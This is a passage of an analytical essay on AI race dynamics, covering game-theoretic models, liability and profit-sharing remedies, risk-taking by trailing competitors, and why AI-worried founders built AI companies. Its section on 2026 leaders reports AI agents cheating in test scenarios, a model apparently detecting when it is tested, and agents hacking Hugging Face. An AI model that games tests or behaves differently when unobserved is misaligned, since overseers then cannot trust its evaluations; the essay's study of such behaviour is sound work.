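The models differ in two assumptions. Abraham and colleagues let both countries choose before the race begins, so *q* depends on whether they trust each other, while Tan starts with a race already under way and treats the rival's deployment as given. The RAND model also makes restraint more attractive. In that model, somebody is sure to build AGI, and if both countries go slowly, it causes no catastrophic harm and each can expect half the prize. Tan's players can get the prize only by deploying a system that might kill them.

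Trust is easier if each country can check what the other is doing. In a longer version of the RAND game, AGI may take many rounds to arrive, and a country that goes slowly can threaten to speed up permanently if the other cheats. This threat works only if the country can detect the cheating, and it works less well if AGI is likely to arrive in the next round, because the cheating country may win before the other can respond.

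*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a rule for how dangerous AGI must be before two players would both rather wait. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual waiting is stable whenever the chance of doom is above 10% (1 / (1 + 9)). A selfish leader whose life would be 10% better after winning would lose ten times as much by dying as they would gain by winning, so their limit is about 9%. Elon Musk and Dario Amodei have both given odds above this, although the disasters they had in mind might not kill them. For someone who hopes AI will let them live for centuries, winning might be as good as dying is bad, and the limit would be 50%.

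In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that pausing can be the best choice even if the rival races. In their model, a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and a winner that paused has none. In one example, two equally capable states face moderate uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires, and the loser gets nothing. If one state pauses while the other races, the pausing state's chance of winning falls from 50% to 32%, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 10%. Pausing is then the better choice if the catastrophe is more than about 2.2 times as bad as winning is good.

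This works because a state that "pauses" in the model can still win. If pausing meant dropping out, as it usually does, the rival would win and the chance of catastrophe would stay at 15%. The catastrophe would again not affect the choice, and racing would be better however bad the catastrophe was. The model is therefore a good argument for developing AI slowly and carefully against a reckless rival, but a weaker one for stopping alone.

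### Does danger make people impatient?

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes another way a greater danger could make people less careful. People care less about the future if they may not live to see it. If the yearly chance of dying is *m* and the yearly chance of human extinction is *M*, a selfish person gives a benefit *t* years away a weight of (1 − *m*)*ᵗ*(1 − *M*)*ᵗ*. With a 1% yearly chance of dying and no risk of extinction, a benefit 20 years away counts for 82% of its full value. If the person learns of a further 2% yearly risk of extinction, it counts for only 55%.

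For a selfish person, the risk of dying and the risk of human extinction work in the same way. People who care about their descendants mind their own death less, because their children can still enjoy the future, but extinction would leave no descendants to enjoy it. In a stable population, someone who valued their descendants as much as themselves would ignore ordinary mortality but still discount the future for the risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who recognise the danger may invest less in preventing it, because the benefits come later.

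They make one exception, for measures that people believe will reduce the risk of extinction. This is a very large exception, since hardly anyone would pay for a safety measure they expected to fail. The paradox might help explain why people neglect slow and uncertain safety research, but not why a company would refuse to spend six months on tests it expected to work.

Impatience could still add to the pressure Tan describes. A leader who thinks rivals will probably destroy the world within ten years has less of a future to protect. Tan's result doesn't depend on impatience, because the catastrophe cancels out however patient the players are.

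### Making the leader pay

Tan proposes two ways to make the catastrophe a deterrent again. One is to make the leader liable for an extra loss that the follower doesn't bear. In the example with a 90% chance of safety, a liability of 2,000 for deploying an unsafe system would raise the smallest prize worth racing for from 11.1 to 233.3. The leader would then deploy only if the prize was worth the danger to itself. Because the follower would also lose 2,000, Tan recommends a liability of 4,000, which would raise the smallest prize to 455.6.

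Even that counts only the two players. If they are companies, nearly all the people who would die are outsiders, and a liability covering their losses would have to be vastly larger.

Nobody can collect damages after extinction, so a company can ignore a penalty that would come due only then. Tan therefore wants the leader to deposit the money in advance with an independent custodian. The leader would forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. Tan concedes that no company or country could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but thinks a smaller deposit would still help.

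His design needs less money than he suggests. In his formula, the leader pays only if the system is unsafe, which happens 10% of the time. But a leader that deployed without a certificate would lose the deposit every time, so a deposit of 200 would deter it as much as a liability of 2,000. Even a tenth of the cost of a catastrophe that could kill everyone is far more than any company could pay. The scheme would also depend on inspectors who could tell whether a system was safe, which nobody yet knows how to do for a superintelligence.

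Courts could instead charge companies for near misses, before a catastrophe leaves no one to compensate. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) outlines a proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil that includes strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, if an AI system did limited harm in a way that could easily have ended in catastrophe, the punitive damages would also charge the company for the risk of that catastrophe. For example, if an accident did 10 million euros of damage but had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing 10 trillion, the company would pay an extra 10 billion.

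Weil admits in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that this fails if a danger is unlikely to give any warning before it kills everyone. He also thinks liability is poorly suited to races. A company that catches up with the leaders may frighten them into being less careful, but a court couldn't reasonably make that company pay for the harm the leaders then caused.

AI companies have also tried to limit their liability. In 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill on catastrophic harms. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), the bill would protect developers from liability if they hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, subject to further conditions. Fortune (2026) reported that experts thought the bill was unlikely to pass. It also reported that Anthropic supported a different bill, which would require safety plans and incident reports.

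### Sharing the prize

Tan's other remedy is to give the follower part of the prize. If the players split it equally, nobody gains by going first, because the leader bears the cost of deploying and gets no larger share. Smaller shares for the follower have surprisingly little effect. In the same example, giving the follower a quarter of the prize raises the smallest prize worth racing for from 11.1 to only 22.2, and giving 40% raises it to 55.6. The follower must receive 48.8% to raise it to 455.6, the threshold when the leader takes account of both players' losses.

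Tan suggests doing this through a windfall clause, in which AI companies promise in advance to share their profits if these become enormous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such a promise to a model of an AI race and finds that companies usually wouldn't want to back out, even once they knew they were winning. The paper therefore treats early pledges as credible.

The money has this effect only if it goes to the rival. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give most of their wealth to charity, but that leaves a losing competitor with nothing. If a winner gave away 80% of a prize of 100 and got no satisfaction from giving, the remaining 20 would still exceed the 11.1 needed to make racing worthwhile.

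Profits are also easier to share than power or fame. A leader who mainly wants to decide how people use superintelligence, or to be remembered for building it, could give a rival half the profits and still keep most of what they wanted from winning.

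## Do competitors who are behind take bigger risks?

Most of these models start with evenly matched rivals, but in a real race somebody is usually ahead. An ice hockey team that is a goal down in the last minute often swaps its goalkeeper for an extra attacker. This makes the team more likely both to score and to concede, but losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. If AI companies think the same way, those behind will take the biggest risks, whoever runs them.

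Suppose a company trails by a distance *d*, and luck then moves it forwards or backwards by a random amount. If luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, the company wins with probability Φ(−*d*/*s*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. For a company that trails by 1, the chances are:

| Spread of luck (*s*) | Follower wins | Leader wins |
|---|---|---|
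| 0.5 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 69.1% |

A wider spread brings −*d*/*s* closer to zero, so the follower's chance of winning rises towards 50% and the leader's falls by the same amount, even though the follower's average position hasn't improved. The follower can even improve its chance by accepting a worse average position. If the gamble with a spread of 2 also set it back by another 0.5, it would still win 22.7% of the time (Φ(−1.5/2)).

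In the model in *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023), the follower gives up once the leader is far enough ahead. Before that, the follower takes a risky move no matter how low its average return is.

None of this requires the follower to like risk. Going from a spread of 0.5 to 2 raises the follower's chance of winning by 28.6 percentage points. By the earlier break-even rule, if winning would make its chief executive's life 10% better, the gamble is worth an added risk of death of up to 2.9% (0.286 × 0.1). The same gamble would lower the leading company's chance of winning by 28.6 points, so its head has no selfish reason to accept any added risk.

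### When everyone can choose

Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader of a long research race picks the safe technology and the laggard picks the risky one. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, lets contestants choose both their effort and their risk, and finds that they take too much risk and work too little. He proposes giving the top prize to the most moderate result, but it is hard to imagine how that would happen in a race to superintelligence.

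With more than two competitors, the leader may want to gamble too. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, model a two-period contest between equally able players in which only first place is rewarded. With three or more players, all of them take as much risk as they can in the first period. In the second, the followers keep gambling, and the leader plays safe only if the lead is large enough.

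To see why, suppose the leader's rivals are level with each other and each takes a gamble with a spread of 1. The leader can play safe or take the same gamble.

| Leader's head start | Against one rival: safe / gamble | Against four rivals: safe / gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% / 64% | 23% / 33% |
| 1 | 84% / 76% | 50% / 49% |
| 2 | 98% / 92% | 91% / 79% |

A leader with only one rival should always play safe. A leader with a small head start over four rivals will probably lose by playing safe, because at least one of the four is likely to get lucky. Cabral and Anderson also find, in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, that patient players take risks when far enough behind and play safe when far enough ahead. They give a condition under which both players take risks when the race is close.

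Frontier AI has about five contenders, so it resembles the right-hand column. We therefore shouldn't expect the company in front to become careful unless it has a comfortable lead.

### Does it help to know who is ahead?

In these models, a risky strategy makes results more variable. Skipping safety tests is a different kind of risk, because it speeds a company up but also makes a disaster more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off.

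Each team has a capability somewhere between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams, or how much they mind losing.

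If no team knows even its own capability, all *n* teams choose the same safety level, *s*. Cutting safety slightly, by *ε*, raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cut also makes disaster more likely by *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so teams choose that level, or full safety if it is above 1.

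With two teams and an enmity of 1, which makes a rival's success as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster depends on what the teams know:

| Range of capability (*μ*) | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The risk falls as *μ* rises, because dropping every precaution adds just 1 to a team's score, whatever the value of *μ*. Surprisingly, the risk tends to rise as the teams learn more.

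When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take fewer precautions. A team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of only 0.25, while a team with a capability of 2 or more takes every precaution. But the more capable team always wins, so a weak team's recklessness can cause a disaster only if its rival is even weaker.

When every team has full information, the danger comes from a leader with a small lead. The second team could drop all its precautions to catch up, so the leader has to limit its own precautions to stay ahead. A follower can therefore make the race dangerous without winning it. If the lead is 0.25, the highest safety level that keeps the leader ahead is 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1, the leader can take full precautions.

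Less hostile teams take fewer risks. If *μ* is 1 and enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42% when all capabilities are public and 56% when they are private, so openness now reduces the danger. Adding more teams usually increases the danger. With *μ* at 2, an enmity of 1 and no information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60%.

Armstrong's team assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race that luck can also decide. Two countries that learn each other's capabilities may race less hard if they are far apart, or drop their precautions if they are close. In this model, public information about capabilities is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead is almost certain to win.

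AI companies are somewhere between the two cases. They publish benchmark scores and test each other's products, but they have stronger models they haven't released, so a company can easily believe it is behind when it isn't. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to look into atomic weapons, later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

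### Fund managers and weightlifters

Investors put a lot of money into the mutual funds that did best in the past year, which makes each calendar year like a contest. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year increased their volatility more in the following months than funds that were ahead.

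This famous result may be a statistical mistake. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found that the pattern disappeared when using daily returns instead of monthly ones. A fund's return on one day is related to its return on the next, which biased the monthly estimates of volatility.

Chen and his co-authors found a different pattern in daily returns from 1999 to 2022. Compared with funds in the middle, the leading funds cut their yearly volatility by about 0.42 percentage points after June, as the theory predicts. The funds with the largest leads cut it most. But the trailing funds also cut theirs, by about 0.34 points. The researchers suggest that the trailing funds' managers were afraid of being fired.

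That explanation matters for AI because the chief executive of a company in fourth place may still have a job, a fortune, a reputation and their own life to protect, whereas the simple theory assumes that a loser has nothing left to lose.

Weightlifting gives a cleaner measure of risk because lifters must announce each weight before they try it. This lets researchers see how much risk a lifter meant to take, whether or not the lift succeeded. Genakos and Pagliero (2012) found in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* that lifters just behind the leaders took greater risks than the leaders did. According to an earlier version, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, risk-taking rose from first place to sixth, then fell towards the bottom of the ranking.

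The formula at the start of this section helps explain why the last-placed lifters don't gamble most. For someone who trails by 5 instead of 1, increasing the spread from 0.5 to 2 raises the chance of winning from practically zero to only 0.6%. If a failed lift means losing anything, such as a respectable eighth place, the gamble isn't worth it. In AI, too, we should probably worry more about a company a few months behind than about one that has no hope of catching up.

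*Leading effect risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* examined professional teams in a two-stage competition in which some started with an advantage. The results did not support the prediction that teams take more risk when they are behind.

### An AI race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran the experiment closest to an AI race, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

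In each round, both players chose "safe" or "unsafe" development at the same time. A safe move took a player one step forward and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately. Against a safe rival, an unsafe move paid 2.4 units and a safe move paid 1. Against an unsafe rival, an unsafe move paid 2 units and a safe move paid 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

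The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of their moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who had played unsafe half the time under the 60% maximum had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Before collecting the data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people who were more willing to gamble, as measured by a separate choice between six coin tosses, to play less safely. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose the unsafe option 56% of the time in both groups, and those who had picked riskier coin tosses were no more likely to choose it.

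The researchers added the 10% group later, after players didn't behave as the original model predicted. Unsafe play rose to 64%, but the groups differed in other ways. About 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the researchers accounted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences in unsafe play between the three groups were no longer statistically significant.

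One reason the maximum mattered so little may be that a single unsafe move often offered a large gain for little risk. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a player who also plays safe ties and collects 59 units. A player who makes one unsafe move wins by half a step and, even with the 90% maximum, has only a 10% chance of a setback (0.9 × 1/9), so they collect about 99 units on average.

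The clearest finding was that people copied their rivals' unsafe moves. If a player had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival raised the player's odds of switching to unsafe by 80% to 90%. That would raise a 50% chance of playing unsafe to about 65%.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had just played safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. A result this strong would turn up by chance about 5% of the time if position made no difference. When the researchers left each player's first move out of the analysis, that figure rose to 11%. When a player had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the pattern reversed, and being ahead went with slightly more unsafe play.

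Both findings come from analyses that the researchers devised after their predictions failed. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that they can't show that one move caused the next, since every move depends on the whole game before it. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that reckless people are the cause of dangerous races, because the rival's last move predicted players' behavior quite well, while the direct measure of their taste for risk didn't predict it at all.

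Unlike in an AI catastrophe, only winners and players who tied in the experiment could suffer the setback, so a cautious player could escape all danger by letting the rival win. In Tan's model, holding back offers no protection from a disaster the rival causes. We might therefore expect more unsafe play when the risk is shared, but the experiment didn't test this. Risking a few pounds also isn't much like risking death.

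In August 2026 a team that included both researchers published *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), in which AI language models played a version of the game. The share of unsafe moves in the first five rounds ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In larger games, GPT-5-nano played unsafe more often when it was last than when it was leading, but the order reversed when the team told it to act as a bold executive. It is doubtful how well such models understand the game, since one that the team tested separately recalled 97% of the rules but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. These results are weak evidence of how human executives would behave.

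### Leaders and followers in 2026

By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest public models, and some competitors were close behind. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was about three months behind the best closed models. The best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

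At first sight, companies that are behind seem less careful. For its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute asked a panel of experts to grade eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba a D−. But no company, including the leaders, got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

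The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, records how often AI agents cheat in 25 test scenarios.

| Model | Company | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The last row keeps the table from neatly confirming the theory, because Google has a model near each end. A company can't be both ahead and behind in the same race, so the gap between Google's two models must come from something else, such as their size or training.

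A low score doesn't prove that a company is careful either. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, according to the OpenAI system card that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, so it may behave worse when it doesn't detect a test. And a model can cheat often without being capable enough to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI was one of the leading AI companies when its agents hacked Hugging Face.

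Even if followers are less careful, these comparisons can't show why. Safety research costs money, and the leaders have more to spend. An index based largely on what companies publish will also give a lower score to a company that takes good precautions but discloses little.

The leaders of the companies that are behind also differ from their rivals in other ways. Musk, who heads xAI, may have a taste for risk, and Meta's Zuckerberg seems less worried about catastrophe. Risk tolerance, beliefs about catastrophe and the incentives of being behind would therefore all predict lower grades for these two companies, and there are far too few companies to separate these explanations statistically.

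Several cases don't fit the theory. Safe Superintelligence started out with no plans for early releases, although under the theory a company so far behind should have been in a hurry. Microsoft, whose own models trail those of the leaders, published a draft code in September 2026 that ranks human control above capability and requires its models to accept being shut down, though it hadn't yet used the code in training. Musk responded favourably to Amodei's call for slower development, even though a slowdown that binds everyone would preserve Anthropic's lead.

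Watching how the same company behaves when its position changes would be more informative. Google had long been cautious about releasing its chatbots when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Within weeks, Google's management declared a "code red". In January 2023, *The New York Times* reported that Google was "recalibrating" how much risk it would accept in releasing AI, according to an internal presentation. Google kept the same chief executive, so a change in his taste for risk probably doesn't explain the shift. But ChatGPT also showed that the public would forgive a chatbot's mistakes, which may have changed Google's beliefs about the danger as well as its incentives.

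Leaders can feel the same pressure when others are close behind. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some testers to check its models from several months to a few days, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. If those people were right, OpenAI behaved like the front-runner in Armstrong's model, which gives up some safety to stay ahead when its lead is small.

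That month OpenAI also added to its safety rules that it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Those conditions make OpenAI more careful than the players who simply copied an unsafe move, but a company that made the first unsafe move could still lower the standard for the next company.

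## Why did people who feared an AI catastrophe found AI companies?

DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence each had at least one founder who had warned that AI could destroy humanity. These companies now push each other to hurry. If fear of death made people careful, we might expect those founders to have stayed away from the technology or tried to stop it.

### From DeepMind to Safe Superintelligence

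The year before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg described his fears in a London talk, which Wood (2009) summarises in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*. Legg expected that by the early 2020s many groups would be building AI modelled on the brain, that the most promising groups would get access to the fastest supercomputers, and that nobody would yet have a practical theory of how to make such an AI safe.

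The research group Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded, then called the Singularity Institute, seemed to Legg to want a single coordinated effort to design a provably safe system. In a 2009 blog post, Legg replied that relying on one project would almost certainly fail. He wanted an organisation that worked like a venture capital fund, backing several teams and dropping those that made no progress. It would develop general ideas about safety in the background, then concentrate on safety once a team came close to succeeding. In 2011 he gave another reason for building first: researchers can't make something safe before they understand how it will work.

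By 2015 Google owned DeepMind, which was itself frightening people. That May, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". Two hours later Musk replied that it was "Probably worth a conversation". Both emails come from the court document in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman and Musk announced OpenAI that December.

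The founders feared that people would lose control of AI, but also that someone would use it to rule the world. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). He repeated both fears when he sued OpenAI, and in April 2026 he testified that AI "could kill us all" (Fortune, 2026). He also said that OpenAI existed because Larry Page had called him a "speciesist", and that he had wanted the opposite of Google, "an open-source non-profit" (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*).

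OpenAI meant its openness to prevent a monopoly on AI, but openness could also make accidents more likely. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) responded to OpenAI's launch with a parable in which elites send every household instructions for building a nuclear weapon so that no country can monopolise them. When someone sent Musk the essay, his co-founder Ilya Sutskever replied that OpenAI would share less of its science as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment.

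Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes two main fears. One is that people won't be able to supervise an AI much more capable than they are, just as a novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. The other is that rapid progress will disrupt society and set off races in which companies or countries use AI they can't trust.

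Anthropic's case for building AI is more specific than OpenAI's was. The company argues that the worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that convincing evidence of danger will have to come from such models too. These are good reasons to let safety researchers study frontier models, but they don't show that the researchers need their own company to sell those models.

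Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023. Tan notes that Musk presented xAI's "maximum truth-seeking AI" as a correction to what OpenAI and Google were building. At the launch, Musk argued that a very curious AI would want to keep humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them. This is a weak safety plan because an AI could still harm people it finds interesting, as scientists harm the mice they study.

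Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, where he had helped lead a team that studied how to control AI smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded that team when its leaders left. Like Legg, Sutskever treated safety and capability as problems to solve together. His new company said it would advance AI's capabilities as fast as possible while making sure safety stayed ahead.

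### Were the warnings marketing?

Some critics think the founders never believed their own warnings. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes three versions of this theory, in which the warnings were meant to make the product sound powerful, distract people from the harm AI already does, or persuade governments to ban everyone except a few large companies. Alexander thinks all three are clearly false. He does not always defend OpenAI, as his parable about nuclear weapons shows.

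He points out that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Other people risked losing money to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, even though this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

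The heads of the largest technology companies have also mostly played down the danger. Jeff Bezos called it overhyped in 2018, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he wasn't at all worried about AGI. If fear helped sell AI, we would expect them to have encouraged it too. But a start-up that needs attention and idealistic recruits may gain more from talk of doomsday than an established company that wants governments to leave it alone.

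Alexander's other main argument is that the leaders gave these warnings before they had companies to promote. He traces Amodei's concern to October 2013, eight years before Anthropic, when Amodei didn't work in the technology industry. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), records a debate with Yudkowsky and others about how to make advanced AI safe. Amodei shared the concern but doubted that an AI would necessarily be dangerous just because it used perception methods whose inner workings nobody understood.

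The timing is weaker evidence about the other founders. Altman warned about superhuman AI in February 2015, only three months before he proposed the project to Musk. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports that he said in June he would spend perhaps $100 billion on AI safety research if he were president, but by then he was already planning OpenAI. Legg was also thinking about how to fund AGI in the year he gave his Halloween talk.

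Alexander makes a strong case that the fear was real, but that doesn't explain why the founders responded by building AI. A sincere person can still want fame, misjudge whether their company will help, or repeat an old warning when it is most profitable. Founders who were sincere in 2013 may also no longer be sincere in 2026.

### The saviour premium

If the founders were sincere, they may have thought that the world would be safer with them in front. Tan adds this belief to his model of the race, in which a catastrophe costs each player *D*, deploying costs *I* and the winner takes a prize worth *V*. Let *π*ₛ be the chance that the founder's own system is safe, and *π*ᵣ the chance that the rival's is. Leading is then better than following by

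*π*ₛ*V* − *I* + *D*(*π*ₛ − *π*ᵣ).

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It is how much founders think they would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, multiplied by how bad the catastrophe would be.

In the earlier example, *D* is 2,000 and *I* is 10. A founder who thinks their own system is 92% likely to be safe and the rival's 90% has a saviour premium of 40 (2,000 × 0.02). That is more than the cost of deploying, so leading looks right even if the prize is worth nothing. The founder would break even with an advantage of half a percentage point, or a twentieth of a point if *D* were 20,000.

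In Tan's basic model, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision to race, but here the survival stake gives founders who fear the catastrophe more a stronger reason to race. Even a selfish person who dislikes risk and doesn't want money could start an AI company because they are terrified of dying, as long as they trusted themselves more than their rivals.

This way of thinking was common among people who worried about AI, not only those who later ran companies. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said that civilisation wasn't dealing with the problem, "so our mission: just go do it". He meant building a safe AI, though not necessarily at his own institute. He now wants nobody to build superintelligence.

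A founder can be right about being safer and still do harm by entering. Suppose the new competition makes everyone hurry and lowers each system's chance of being safe by three percentage points. With no prize, the results are:

| | Founder leads | Rival leads |
|---|---|---|
| Equally safe (both 90%) | −210 | −200 |
| Founder safer (92% against 90%) | −170 | −200 |
| Founder safer, but the race makes both less safe (89% against 87%) | −230 | −260 |

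A founder who expected −170 gets −230 at best, which is worse than the −200 they would have got by staying out. But once the race has started, leading is still 30 points better than following. The founder can truthfully say that giving up now would make the world more dangerous, even though starting the company was a mistake.

A newcomer also might not win. If competing reduces the founder's payoff by 10 whether or not they come first, a one-in-four chance of leading only just offsets that loss in the second row (0.25 × 40 = 10). In 2018 Musk told OpenAI that even with Tesla's money behind it, the probability of becoming a counterweight to Google was small.

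Nobody can measure a two-point difference in the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, so founders can easily overrate how safe their own companies are. The companies can't all be the safest, although each could be safer than the one it set out to beat. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 grades give some support to Anthropic's belief that it is careful, but they put it level with OpenAI, which its founders had left. The grades don't support Musk's belief that xAI would be a safer alternative, since xAI scored below both OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

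### It takes only one optimist

Even if most people who could found an AI company judged it too dangerous, one who disagreed would be enough to start the race. This is the unilateralist's curse, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in 2016. It can happen even when everyone involved shares the same goals.

Suppose starting a frontier AI company is harmful, and each of five well-meaning groups has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). With ten groups, it is 65%. If the five groups instead voted and followed the majority, the chance of a mistake would fall to about 0.9%, because at least three would have to be wrong.

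The founders' mistakes were probably not independent, since they read the same books and knew each other. Altman thanked Amodei in particular for commenting on his 2015 posts about the danger. If all five groups always made the same mistake, the chance that anyone acted would be only 10%, but no group could then correct the others, and a vote wouldn't help.

The curse fits the first company better than the later ones. Legg and his co-founders started DeepMind when hardly anyone else was trying to build AGI. By 2015 Altman could argue that Google was already doing it, so holding back would not prevent the danger. He may have been right, but each decision to start another company could still make the race worse.

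OpenAI's founders saw the danger of relying on one person's judgement. Altman's first plan gave five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, the final say on how to use the technology. In November 2015 he proposed requiring the board's approval to release anything that might endanger humanity. These safeguards covered what to do with a powerful AI, but the founders decided among themselves whether to start another project to build one.

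### Seeing the danger and the prize

The belief that AI will become enormously powerful could have led people both to warn about AI and to found AI companies. It gives them a reason to fear the technology and a reason to want to build it, while people who think AI will never matter much have neither reason. Fear itself may therefore not have led anyone to found a company.

Suppose that in 2010 one AI researcher in 100 expected human-level AI within their lifetime, that half of these feared it would kill everyone, and that the other 99 in 100 gave the matter no thought. If only those who expected human-level AI founded AGI companies, and the fearful and the hopeful were equally likely to do so, half of the founders would fear extinction, compared with one in 200 of all researchers. An outsider might wrongly conclude that fear had driven them to found the companies, or that they were lying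 about being afraid.

Some evidence supports this explanation. Legg told TIME that he used to bring up AGI and its risks to see how people reacted, because many thought it was "completely bonkers" and he valued comfort with such ideas. People who passed this test would have taken both the promise and the danger seriously. *Core views on AI safety* likewise opens by comparing AI's likely effects to those of the industrial and scientific revolutions, before discussing the risks.

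But some people build AI without believing that it will be powerful and dangerous. Mark Zuckerberg set up a large AI laboratory in 2013 and thought fears of AI were "hysterical". Many people who do hold this belief have never founded an AI company. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to warn about its dangers. The belief can explain why founders are unusually worried, but something else has to explain why these particular people decided to build AI.

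### Ambition

The founders have often accused each other of wanting power. In 2017 they agreed that OpenAI needed a profit-making company to pay for computers, but they fell out over who would run it. Musk wanted to start with control and more than half of the shares, though he expected his influence to fall to 25% as the board grew to 16 members. That September, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote to remind him that OpenAI was supposed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" and that he feared Demis Hassabis might create one. They argued that it therefore made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself.

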